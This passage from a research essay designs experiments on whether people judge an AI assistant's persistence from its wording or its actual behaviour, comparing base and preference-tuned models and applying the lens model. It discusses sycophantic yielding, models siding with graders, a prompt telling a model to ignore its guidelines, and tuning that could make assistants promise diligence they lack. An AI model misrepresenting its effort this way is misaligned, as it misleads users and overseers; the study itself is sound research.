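After 20 runs, the warm style could still do anything from reducing the retry rate by 40 points to raising it by 10. After 400 runs, the experimenter can rule out any change of 10 points or more. After 2,000 runs, the experimenter can be fairly sure that the warm style changes the retry rate, but by less than the margin.

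The margin should depend on the effect the experimenter wants to explain. If the warm style raises raters' predictions by 25 points, a change of at most 5 points in actual behaviour could not account for most of that increase. If it raises predictions by only 6 points, a 5-point margin is much too wide. Narrower margins require more runs. If both true retry rates are 60%, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence requires about 410 runs per style for a 10-point margin and about 1,640 for a 5-point margin. The experimenter should choose the margin before seeing any results, because almost any two styles will count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

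Published results can sometimes be used for an equivalence test. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated relationship-seeking assistants 0.22 points more helpful than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from −1.85 to +2.29. If we consider differences below 3 points unimportant, we can conclude that the two kinds of assistant seemed equally helpful. These ratings don't show that the assistants actually gave equally good help.

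Equal averages can also hide changes that cancel out. A warm assistant might retry more often on easy repairs and less often on hard ones. The experimenter should test each kind of task separately, and should also test other behaviours that raters could notice, such as how long the assistant works and whether it reports its failures honestly. None of these tests are needed when the experimenter rewrites a finished log, because every version describes the same actions.

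### Changing what a machine does instead

Some experiments do the reverse of varying style, changing behaviour while appearance stays the same. In Gao, Newman and Scholl's experiments with chasing discs, for example, only the movement of the chasing disc, called the wolf, varied. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* (Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a robot's behaviour significantly affected how much agency people saw in it, while its appearance did not. It also describes a study in which robots that looked human received higher ratings for experience, the capacity to sense and feel, than robots that looked mechanical.

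If the same applies to software, raters may pay more attention to an assistant's log than the chatbot experiments suggest. But an assistant's messages often contain information about its plans, and a robot's face does not. A non-significant effect of appearance is also only weak evidence that appearance has no effect.

Shimoyama and colleagues' own experiment shows how difficult it is to change one thing at a time. They had 1,094 people watch two videos of a small robot made of edible gelatin, which conversed in words in one video and responded with baby-like sounds in the other. The talking robot scored higher on agency and the babbling one on experience, and both differences were large. But the robot's movements changed along with its voice, so the experiment cannot separate people's responses to how it sounded from their responses to what it did.

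### A two-by-two design

An experiment can cross style with persistence. The design below would use four versions of one repair job, in which an assistant either retries or quits after a setback and describes its work in either a plain or a personal style.

To control persistence, the experimenter builds two assistants from the same model and adds a simple program that decides whether each one continues after a failed repair. The program ends the job in 16 of 20 runs for one assistant and 2 of 20 for the other, and sends the model back to work in the rest. The true rates of persistence are therefore 4 and 18 out of 20. The experimenter then picks a typical run of each assistant, with identical logs up to the setback, and has a model rewrite each log in both styles.

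| Style | Quits after the setback | Retries after the setback |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Repair failed: a required file is missing. Stopping here." | "Repair failed: a required file is missing. Rebuilding it." |
| Personal | "I'm afraid my repair failed, because a file we need is missing. I'm stopping here." | "I'm afraid my repair failed, because a file we need is missing. I'm rebuilding it." |

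The personal messages contain no promise to keep trying and no information that the plain ones lack. After raters see how an assistant handled this job, they see it start another and run into a similar setback. They then predict in how many of 20 runs it would keep trying. Each rater judges four different programs, one for each combination of style and persistence, so nobody sees the same log twice. The study should use dozens of programs, since any single log may have quirks that affect the ratings.

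The average predictions could form several patterns, shown here with invented numbers.

| Plain, quits | Personal, quits | Plain, retries | Personal, retries | What the pattern would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 15 | Raters use the log and ignore style |
| 8 | 13 | 8 | 13 | Raters use style and ignore the log |
| 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | Raters use both, and style adds the same amount in each case |
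| 5 | 12 | 15 | 16 | A personal style makes raters overlook quitting |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 17 | A personal style makes raters take the log more seriously |

The last three patterns differ in their *interaction*, which measures how much the effect of the log depends on the style:

interaction = (personal retries − personal quits) − (plain retries − plain quits)

The interaction is (17 − 9) − (13 − 5) = 0 when style adds the same amount to every prediction. It is −6 when a personal style makes raters overlook quitting, and +7 when it makes them give the log more weight, which could happen if they felt let down by a friendly assistant that gave up. A negative interaction needs some caution because predictions cannot go above 20. If raters already expect a plain assistant to carry on in 19 runs, a personal style can raise that number by at most one.

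If raters used only style, they would expect the assistant with a personal style that quits to carry on in 13 runs, and the plain-style assistant that retries to carry on in 8. The true numbers are 4 and 18. The raters would therefore rank the two assistants in the wrong order, a crossing result that a single underlying property cannot explain. The claim that raters *ignore* style needs a separate equivalence test, perhaps with a margin of one run in 20.

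Style can also affect accuracy without changing the average error. In the pattern where style adds four runs to every prediction, a personal style increases the raters' overestimate for the assistant that quits from one run to five, and reduces their underestimate for the assistant that retries from five runs to one. The average size of the error is three runs in both styles, so a study that reported only this average would find that style made no difference to accuracy. An assistant that gives up easily would still benefit from sounding personal, because people would overestimate it more.

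The design pairs each style equally often with each kind of assistant, so style doesn't predict behaviour in this experiment, and any effect it has on raters' predictions is a mistake. In the assistants people use every day, a personal style might go along with more or less persistence, so raters could be relying on a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

The experimenter could add a third style, in which the personal assistant also promises to keep trying. In the version that quits, raters would watch it break this promise before they predict how it will handle the next job. If the promise still raised their predictions, they would be relying on the assistant's words after seeing direct evidence against them.

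## Comparing base models with their preference-tuned versions

Training determines how style and persistence are paired in the assistants people use, whereas the experimenter chooses the pairing in the two-by-two design. Measuring how preference tuning affects that pairing therefore requires comparing a model before and after the tuning. An experimenter could give a base model and the finished assistant the same broken program and count the promises and retries from each. The counts would probably differ a great deal, but much of the difference would have causes other than preference tuning.

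### Why a plain before-and-after comparison misleads

A base model may not treat a request as something to carry out. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, points out that it may continue a question with another question, because questions often follow one another in its training text. After "Can you fix this program?", the most likely continuation may be a post from a second forum user with the same problem. A scorer would count no repair attempts and record low persistence, although the model had never started a repair.

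The chat format causes a similar problem. Developers train assistants on conversations with special markers that show whose turn it is, and a base model may be unable to interpret them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small Qwen3 base model produced gibberish when its prompts contained these markers. The researchers therefore gave the base model plain text and its tuned version the chat format, so their comparison mixed the effects of training with those of format.

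Tuning also changes a model's abilities, sometimes for the worse. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that all but one of the base models tested beat their tuned versions at medical calculations when the prompt included one worked example.

A base model may already have been trained on dialogues and records of agents at work, because some developers now add these to the later part of pretraining. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed one of their own models through this process. Its success rate on software repairs rose from 10% to 27% during the stage that introduced agent records, before any tuning. The same stage also trained the model to handle longer texts, which may account for part of the gain. A base model like this may retry after a failure because it was trained on thousands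 of logs in which agents did so.

### Checkpoints, formats and worked examples

Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, so outsiders can test every stage. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 series of open models. Their prompts described an action, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. A user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels to make the conversation readable for base models, and questions with known answers to identify checkpoints that could not follow it.

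In most of the series, this kind of yielding appeared before preference tuning, although people often blame preference tuning for it. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, disagreement raised the probability of abandoning the first verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. The increase reached 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, which introduced instruction data. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until fine-tuning on dialogues. The effect typically changed by 11 points between the base model and the final release, rising in some series and falling in others. Researchers studying persistence could make the same mistake if they tested only released assistants and attributed their retries to the last stage of training.

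To separate the effects of training from those of format, experimenters can test both versions of a model in both formats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses this design and also tests 14 other wordings of the prompt. If a cue appears only when the tuned model sees the chat format, then both the training and the format are needed to produce it. But no single format is fair to both versions. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) first gave all models identical prompts, then retested 21 tuned models in the formats they were trained on, because the identical prompts could have put them at a disadvantage.

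Worked examples can show a base model what to do without changing its weights. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which base and tuned models both continued a plain text that began with six solved examples. The examples used rules that did not appear in the test, so they showed the task without revealing the answers. Such examples do not remove every difference between base and tuned models. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), worked examples raised the accuracy of the Gemma 2 9B base model by 20 to 54 percentage points, which closed much of the gap with its tuned version, but the base model still set out its reasoning in the required numbered steps at most 22% of the time.

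Qin and colleagues extended this approach to long tasks. They presented each task as a log for the base model to continue, and began the log with a few steps taken by a tuned model. Base models commonly failed by submitting their work before editing anything or by repeating the same action. The first time each failure occurred, the software gave a short hint, such as a suggestion to try something different. It ended the run if that failure happened again. With this help, the best base models solved more than a third of the software repairs on a single try. Tuned models edited, tested, recovered from errors and submitted their work more reliably, but Qin and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive because the two kinds of model worked under different conditions.

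This is the closest existing evidence on persistence before and after tuning, but the help needed to obtain it makes it hard to interpret. A hint to try something different supplies some of the persistence that an experimenter would want to measure. The opening steps might too, since a base model that continues the log of a determined agent may simply keep writing about a determined agent. To test this, an experimenter could begin some logs with an agent that retries on an earlier, unrelated job and others with an agent that gives up on it. If the base model's retry rate closely follows the opening, the rate reflects the character in the log, and the base model may have no single level of persistence to compare with the assistant's. The tuned model should get the same openings, because a smaller response to them would itself be an effect of training.

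### Adjusting for ability

Everitt and colleagues' capability-conditioned score is useful here because it compares each model with its own potential. Suppose random choices would score zero, a base model scores 0.2 on a task, and tests of its separate skills suggest it could score 0.4. Its tuned version scores 0.6 and could score 0.9. The raw score has tripled, but the share of its ability that the model uses has risen only from 0.50 to 0.67. The skills tests must also suit the base model. If it fails them because of their format, the tests will underestimate its potential, and its goal-directedness will look too high.

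A model's apparent potential also depends on how many tries it gets. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their tuned versions on tasks that required several steps and tool use. The tuned models usually did better on a single try. When both versions had up to 128 separate tries at each task, the base model often solved more tasks at least once. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated shopping task.

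| Outcome over 128 tries | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0% of tasks | 26.0% of tasks |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

These were fresh starts rather than retries after a setback, but the results still matter when choosing tasks for a persistence test. When this tuned model fails at a task, there is a good chance it would fail every time, so giving up may be sensible. The base model's failures are more often due to chance, so another attempt is more likely to succeed. A fair test would use tasks that both versions solve some of the time.

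Oh and colleagues also found that testing base and tuned models under identical conditions can be unfair. A simple prompt and a more forgiving way of calling tools raised eight base models' average success on one benchmark from 6% to 16%, but tuned models did worse with the same set-up. Experimenters should report each version's results both under shared conditions and under the conditions that suit it best. A difference in persistence that appears in only one of these comparisons may come from the set-up.

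### Where an assistant's "I" comes from

Šekrst traced how OLMo 2 1B came to talk about itself, using the base model, the checkpoints after dialogue training and preference tuning, and the released assistant, which had also undergone reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The questions covered ten subjects, including consciousness, feelings, preferences and fear of being shut down. Each question appeared in five settings, such as a direct question or a story about a chatbot, and the model continued each prompt 25 times.

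The table shows how often the model spoke as an AI across all settings, and how often it said yes to a direct question. Šekrst prompted the tuned checkpoints in both chat format and plain text.

| Checkpoint | Spoke as an AI: chat format | Spoke as an AI: plain text | Said yes: chat format | Said yes: plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 1.8% | – | 30.0% |
| After dialogue training | 31.1% | 7.1% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
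| After preference tuning | 33.5% | 5.5% | 12.4% | 26.0% |
| Released assistant | 33.8% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 32.4% |

Dialogue training made the model write in the first person as an AI by default. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the training dialogues, compared with 0.28 times in a large collection of web text similar to the one used for pretraining. Preference tuning then barely changed how often the model wrote as an AI, but it halved the rate of claims to have feelings, consciousness and the like. In the base model's text, "I" usually referred to an imagined human speaker, so its 30% figure does not mean that it was claiming an inner life for itself.

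Much of this disappeared when Šekrst removed the chat format. The tuned checkpoints still produced text in the voice of an AI three to four times as often as the base model, so training had changed the weights, but their rate of yes answers was about the same. Plain text is unfamiliar input for a chat-trained model, which may account for some of the change. *As a Language Model* (2026) also found that the chat format switches how a model refers to itself, and that steering the model's activations can reproduce the switch.

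The effect of tuning also depended on how the question was worded. When Šekrst told the model to ignore its guidelines and say plainly whether it was conscious, it said yes in 3 of 25 replies after dialogue training and in 19 of 25 replies from the released version. A rater who saw replies to only one prompt would get a misleading picture of how the model talks.

Another of Šekrst's measures, which needs no chat format or reply, compares the probability the model assigns to sentences such as "I want to keep existing" with that of matched sentences about others, such as "She wants to keep existing". The base model assigned slightly higher probability to the first-person versions on average. After dialogue training, it assigned higher probability to the sentences about others, and preference tuning reversed less than half of that shift. Some of the sentences concern wanting and curiosity, so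 they are closer to goals than the questions about consciousness. However, none concerns a promise to finish a job, and the model tested has only one billion parameters, so much larger models may give different results.

### Does training on approval amplify agency cues?

It seems natural to assume that people like human-sounding assistants, and that training on their approval therefore makes assistants sound more and more like someone with goals. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, tested the first part of this assumption on more than 400,000 examples. Their measure, HumT, uses an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate whether a text *s* sounds like something a person said:

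HumT(*s*) = log [ (*P*("He said *s*") + *P*("She said *s*")) / *P*("It said *s*") ]

"Hello!" gets a positive score and a piece of computer code gets a negative one. Text with personal pronouns, especially "I", or warm language tends to score higher.

In all five preference datasets, the preferred answers were less human-like on average than the rejected ones. Four of the datasets recorded people's choices, and the fifth recorded an AI model's judgments. The difference was largest, at about 4%, in a dataset with many questions about contested values. For greetings, however, people preferred replies that were about 3% more human-like. In a separate study, annotators complained that the more human-like replies were wordy or pretended to care.

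People may have rejected the answers for reasons other than tone. In many pairs, the two answers came from different models, and the weaker model may also have been the one that opened with pleasantries. But the reason hardly matters for predicting the effect of training, because a model trained on these choices will move away from anything the rejected answers have in common. When Cheng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on 500 preference pairs selected without regard to tone, its answers became less human-like. Another copy, trained only on pairs in which the preferred answer was also the less human-like one, changed more.

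Assistants' answers were still more human-like than web text, though less so than people's answers to the same questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference from web text to tuning in general. Together with Šekrst's results, these findings suggest that dialogue training gives assistants a conversational manner and that preference tuning then removes some of it. But web pages and chat replies are different kinds of writing, so a direct test would compare the same model's answers before and after each training stage.

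Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, give a mathematical reason why preference training can move a model away from human behaviour. They used questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people had both written the answers and voted on them. A model that imitates people should learn from all the answers to a question equally. Preference training gives some answers more weight:

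weight of answer *i* = *e*<sup>*λs<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*λs<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's standardised score from voters, and *λ* sets how strongly that score affects the answer's weight. If a question has two answers with scores of +1 and −1, a *λ* of 1 gives them weights of 88% and 12%. A *λ* of −1 swaps these weights, and a *λ* of 0 makes them equal. Any value other than 0 makes the training target differ from the mix of answers that people wrote.

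As predicted, models trained with weights favouring either popular or unpopular answers assigned a lower probability to new human answers than models trained with equal weights did. Forty models trained with the same weights shuffled at random among the answers also did worse than the equal-weight models, so the drop did not depend on which answers people preferred.

Yuan and colleagues found that the effect of a standard preference-tuning method depended on the model they started with. Models that had first learned to imitate human answers wrote less like people after tuning, in all four combinations of model and data. Ordinary assistants wrote more like people in three of the four, because the preference pairs consisted entirely of human answers and these models could learn from them too. Developers often use pairs of answers written by models, which would not offer this benefit. *Post-training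 makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also found a loss of human-likeness in released models, with base models predicting human behaviour better in almost every direct comparison.

A model can be less like people in this sense and still show more agency cues. Few people end every reply with "I'll keep trying", so a model that did would be further from human behaviour, but it would give observers more reason to expect persistence. The results of Yuan and colleagues therefore leave open whether preference tuning adds or removes such cues.

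The findings of Šekrst and of Cheng and colleagues count against the assumption that approval always amplifies agency cues. The effect of approval probably depends on whose approval developers collect and how. Šekrst cites earlier work by Perez and colleagues in which models trained with human feedback endorsed claims of consciousness more strongly than models trained without it. People who choose between two answers may also reward different things than those who decide each day whether to return to an assistant. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the moderately relationship-seeking version was the most engaging.

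None of these studies counts statements of intention separately at each stage, although those are the cues most closely related to persistence. People may dislike pleasantries such as "Happy to help!" because they waste time, but welcome "I'll check the tests again before I finish". Cutting the pleasantries could make an assistant seem more determined if observers take brevity as a sign of concentration.

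### Changes beneath the wording

Tuning also changes how models process text and how they behave. Han and colleagues found that models' self-ratings were more stable after tuning, and in Højmark and colleagues' study of o3, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports changes that seem more closely related to agency. During pretraining, a model predicts text it did not write and cannot affect. An assistant's words become part of its next input, so it could benefit from treating them differently from text written by others.

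Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs that a model recognizes its own text by measuring its entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it is certain of one. Five assistants answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every assistant had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such difference. The researchers call the lower entropy implicit recognition, but it does not require the model to identify itself as the author. A model usually assigns high probability to its own text, and reading high-probability text tends to make its next predictions more confident.

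They then tested OLMo 3 32B after each stage of training. The base model showed essentially no recognition. After fine-tuning on dialogues, the model showed recognition only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. After preference tuning, it also did so when the text was in the user's turn or had no chat format, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks strengthened the effect. So preference tuning, which rewards preferred answers, changed more than the model's manner. The effect may depend on size, since among other models it was absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

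Tuned models also choose a topic before they start to answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave both versions of Llama 3.1 70B open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Over 50 answers to each prompt, the tuned model chose from far fewer topics than the base model. This narrower range could reflect a habit of naming common answers such as "pizza", so the researchers also tested whether the model had stored a choice before answering. When they began the tuned model's answer with "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the prompt had asked about haggis. In the base model, the rest of the answer had lower entropy when they began it this way.

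In another test, the tuned model chose a topic freely and was then asked to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Before it reported, the researchers replaced its stored activations for the prompt with those from a prompt about a specific topic. In all eight subject areas, they could make the model wrongly report that the start was not its own. This suggests that the model keeps a record of what it intended to write about and can check its answer against that record. These tests compare only a base model with a finished assistant, so they cannot show which stage of training is responsible.

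Making a choice in advance that guides what follows is part of pursuing a goal, but writing a few hundred words about haggis involves no obstacle, so it doesn't show persistence. Low entropy doesn't indicate persistence either. A model that repeatedly sends the same failing command may be almost certain of its next token, while one that is looking for a new repair may have many plausible next tokens. An early commitment could even make an assistant less persistent in pursuing the outcome if it sticks to a method that has stopped working. Asvin G. and Lindsey also did not test long tasks, in which a model's own words alternate with files and error messages.

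Their results create a problem for some of the remedies above. An opening written by another model, or a first verdict written by the researchers, may be ordinary text to a base model but unexpected to a tuned one, which may then behave less typically. Experimenters can check this by having each version continue its own earlier steps in some runs and another model's in others.

Average scores can also hide changes in behaviour. Huang and Cai recorded how often each model yielded to disagreement and on which questions. They then tried to predict the question-by-question pattern in six released models from earlier checkpoints. On their scale, 0 means that a checkpoint's responses to disagreement add nothing to what its ordinary answers predict, and 1 means perfect prediction. Each model's own preference-tuned checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98. The base model scored at most 0.15, and models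 trained from the same base by other routes scored at most 0.44. Two assistants could likewise have the same retry rate but be stopped by different obstacles, so a study of training should compare persistence on each obstacle separately.

### Two copies of one model

A cleaner experiment would first give a base model a short course of dialogue training in a plain style, so that it can hold a conversation and use tools. It would then train two copies of that model, one only on style and the other only on results. Comparing each copy with the model they started from would show what each kind of training adds.

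Existing models come close to parts of this design. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three kinds of training that start from the OLMo 3 7B base model: one for conversation, one for explicit reasoning, and one that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They differ in data and methods, and none targets style alone. DumT, Cheng and colleagues' method of training on less human-like answers, comes closer to producing a style-only copy, but its paired answers differ in content as well as tone, and the model's score on a general benchmark also changed.

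For the style copy, the experimenter can use pairs of repair logs with identical actions and information, one with personal messages and one with plain messages. The personal log always counts as the better one. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference tuning, then increases the quantity

log [*π*(personal) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(personal)] − log [*π*(plain) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(plain)]

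where *π* is the probability that the copy assigns to a log and *π*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the starting model assigns to it. Only the words of the messages should count towards these probabilities. If the actions counted too, the copy could learn that retries go with personal messages and not with plain ones, and the training would no longer concern style alone.

The copy trained on results tries to repair broken programs and receives a reward of 1 if hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail. Nobody rates its messages. Many of the training tasks should require a second or third attempt, or the copy may learn to make better first repairs without becoming more persistent.

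A third copy should train on the style pairs with the preferred log chosen at random, because Yuan and colleagues found that even random weights change a model. The experimenter should repeat each kind of training several times from different random seeds, since a difference between two single copies could be due to chance. The model should be fairly large, because the smallest models that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested did not show self-recognition.

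The experimenter then gives every copy new repair jobs, counts how often it promises to keep trying, and records how often it retries after a setback. Separate tests check whether it can carry out each step. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Model | Runs with a promise | Retries after a promise | Retries without a promise | Retries overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 40% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
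| Style copy | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Results copy | 40% | 90% | 75% | 81% |

The style copy's output contains more promises than the results copy's, but the style copy persists less, so one underlying property cannot explain both measures. The style copy would also produce cue decoupling if observers trusted promises as much as before, because its promises are no longer associated with more retries.

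The style copy might also retry more often. The promises in its context could cause this, or training could have changed the model's behaviour more directly. The experimenter can test this by replacing each personal message with a plain one before the copy computes its next action. If the retry rate returns to 60%, the personal messages were causing the extra retries. If it stays high, the increase does not depend on having those messages in the context.

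Human raters reward both style and results, and the balance depends on what they see. Researchers could therefore train two more copies on ordinary human ratings, one using raters who read only the closing message and the other using raters who also run the repaired program. If the first resembled the style copy and the second resembled the results copy, developers could influence whether an assistant's promises predict its behavior by changing what they show raters.

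## Comparing human ratings with behavioural scores across many systems

Training several copies of one model can show how promises and persistence diverge, but not whether they have diverged in the assistants people use, which many developers trained with different data and methods. To find out, a researcher has to sample many systems, code the cues in their messages, measure how persistently each one works, and ask observers what they expect of it.

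The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised the *lens model* for data of this kind, which uses cues to link people's judgments to the thing they are judging. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) gives an example in which three pathologists examined 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and judged how severe each case was. Their judgments had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. Either the slides contained little information about survival or the pathologists misread it. The lens model can distinguish these explanations.

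### The lens model equation

Researchers fit the model with two regressions. A regression finds the weights that make a sum of cues predict something as well as possible. In a study of assistants, the first would predict each system's measured persistence from its cues, and the second would use the same cues to predict one observer's judgments. The observer's accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between those judgments and the measured persistence:

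*r* = *G* × *R*<sub>e</sub> × *R*<sub>s</sub> + *C* × √(1 − *R*<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − *R*<sub>s</sub>²)

| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *R*<sub>e</sub> | Predictability | How closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the systems' persistence |
| *R*<sub>s</sub> | Consistency | How closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the observer's judgments |
| *G* | Matching | How closely the two weighted sums agree with each other |
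| *C* | Unmodelled agreement | How closely the leftovers agree, meaning the parts of persistence and judgment that the sums miss |

All four terms are correlations. *R*<sub>s</sub> is low if an observer weights a cue differently from one transcript to the next, or relies on a cue the researcher did not code. *C* is above zero if that uncoded cue is also valid. For example, observers might notice how quickly an assistant replies when the researcher has coded only its words.

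If *R*<sub>e</sub> is 0.6, *R*<sub>s</sub> is 0.9 and *C* is 0, an observer whose cue weights are close to those that best predict the behavioural score (*G* = 0.8) has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.43. With a *G* of 0.2, accuracy is only 0.11. The table shows how this difference could arise with two cues that are uncorrelated with each other: whether an assistant names the cause of a failure, and how warm it sounds.

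| | Correlation with naming the cause | Correlation with warmth | *G* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured persistence | 0.60 | 0 | – | – |
| First observer's judgments | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Second observer's judgments | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

A cue's validity is its correlation with measured persistence, and its use is its correlation with an observer's judgments. Both observers read the same transcripts and are equally consistent, but the second does worse because that observer relies mostly on warmth, which is not correlated with persistence here.

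People often do fairly well in lens-model studies. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combines results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. On average, accuracy was 0.55, *G* was 0.81, *R*<sub>e</sub> was 0.79, *R*<sub>s</sub> was 0.80 and *C* was 0.05. But *G* averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. An assistant's messages contain far more than three possible cues, so observers may find it harder to weight them correctly.

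Because *r* is a correlation, a uniform error does not change it. Someone who expects five retries too many from every assistant gets the same *r* as someone who expects the right number. A study should therefore also report the average error, which can be calculated from the paid predictions.

### How people try to spot AI-written text

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran a similar pair of regressions for a different judgment. They had the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 write self-descriptions in the style of Airbnb hosts, dating-site users and freelancers. In three main experiments, 4,000 participants read a mix of these and self-descriptions written by people, and judged which were AI-generated. They were right 50–52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Some participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and others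 were told after each answer whether they were right, but neither made a difference.

Yet participants agreed with one another more than they would have by guessing, so they shared some mistaken ideas. The table shows how several features affected their suspicions and how the same features related to the real source. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature is associated with higher odds of suspicion, or of actual AI authorship.

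| Feature | Odds ratio for suspicion of AI | Odds ratio for actual AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Words about family | 0.91 | 1.01 (not significant) |

Participants were right to suspect repetitive or nonsensical text. They took grammatical problems, long words and contractions as evidence for the opposite of what these features indicated. First-person pronouns and family words made them less suspicious without justification.

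Better weighting would have helped only a little. In a separate task, other people marked which texts were repetitive or nonsensical. A rule that used only those marks identified the source correctly 58.8% of the time. In lens-model terms, *G* was low, but *R*<sub>e</sub> was probably low too, at least for the cues people could easily report.

Jakesch and colleagues then used the difference between cue use and cue validity to make generated text seem more human. They trained classifiers to predict participants' judgments, generated many new self-descriptions, and kept those in the top fifth for predicted humanness. New participants judged these to be human-written 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for text that people had written. Preference tuning could likewise lead a model to make more promises without making it more diligent, if raters take promises as a sign of diligence.

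No direct replication seems to have appeared, but later studies have found similar mistakes with other kinds of text. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), people often took signs of emotion as evidence that a person had written a piece of health advice, and such cues misled them about AI-written advice on diabetes. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), participants identified the source of scam text messages 52.0% of the time, citing cues such as formality, grammar and emojis. The messages did contain usable information about their source, because a classifier could still separate the AI-written ones from the human-written ones after the researchers had standardised length, punctuation and emojis. However, the classifier might not work on messages from other sources.

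Raters' experience with AI can make a large difference to their accuracy. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five such people judged whether 300 articles were written by AI, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. They relied heavily on words typical of AI, but also considered formality, originality and clarity. A study of perceived goals should therefore record how much its raters use assistants, since a sample of novices could make people look worse at judging persistence than regular users are. But regular users may recognise AI style well and still be poor at predicting what an assistant will do after a setback.

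### Fitting the model before and after preference tuning

To estimate cue decoupling, a researcher can collect base models and their preference-tuned versions, give the base models the help they need to attempt the tasks, and fit the lens model separately to each group. The same observers should judge both groups. In the invented example below, observers rely entirely on promises to keep trying, which have a correlation of 0.9 with their judgments. The other cue, naming the cause of a failure, is uncorrelated with both the judgments and the promises.

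| Systems | Validity of a promise | Validity of naming the cause | *R*<sub>e</sub> | *G* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Tuned models, if no other cue becomes valid | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Tuned models, if naming the cause becomes valid | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Both possible results are cases of cue decoupling and involve the same loss of accuracy, but they need different remedies. If *R*<sub>e</sub> falls, the coded cues no longer predict persistence well, so using them better would hardly help. Observers would need other evidence, such as the action log. If *G* falls while *R*<sub>e</sub> stays the same, the messages are as informative as before, and observers could recover their accuracy by attending to a different cue.

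Users might not discover that cue on their own. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that learning the outcomes of past cases improved people's judgments, but information about how the cues related to the outcomes did help. Showing users which cues currently predict persistence may therefore work better than leaving them to learn from an assistant's successes and failures.

Research on lying has compared the same two explanations. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) used the lens model to test whether people detect lies badly because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars give few valid ones. It found that the shortage of valid cues mattered more, so poor lie detection is mainly a case of low *R*<sub>e</sub>.

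Neither term is easy to interpret alone. *R*<sub>e</sub> can fall simply because tuned models resemble one another. If they all retry after 85% to 90% of failures, there is little variation for any cue to predict. Researchers should also report the raw difference, such as how many percentage points higher an assistant's retry rate is after a promise.

*G* can change because the correlation between cues changes. If persistence depends only on naming the cause and observers look only at promises, *G* equals the correlation between those two cues. That correlation might be 0.9 among base models and 0.2 among tuned models that make promises indiscriminately. *G* would then fall by the same amount, even though observers still looked only at promises and naming the cause was just as valid a cue. Reporting each cue's validity and use alongside *G* would reveal this.

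*Represented but misread* has already fitted the equation to models before and after post-training, but with the models as judges, deciding whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. Because every model judged the same messages, *R*<sub>e</sub> could not change, and any difference came from the judge's side of the equation.

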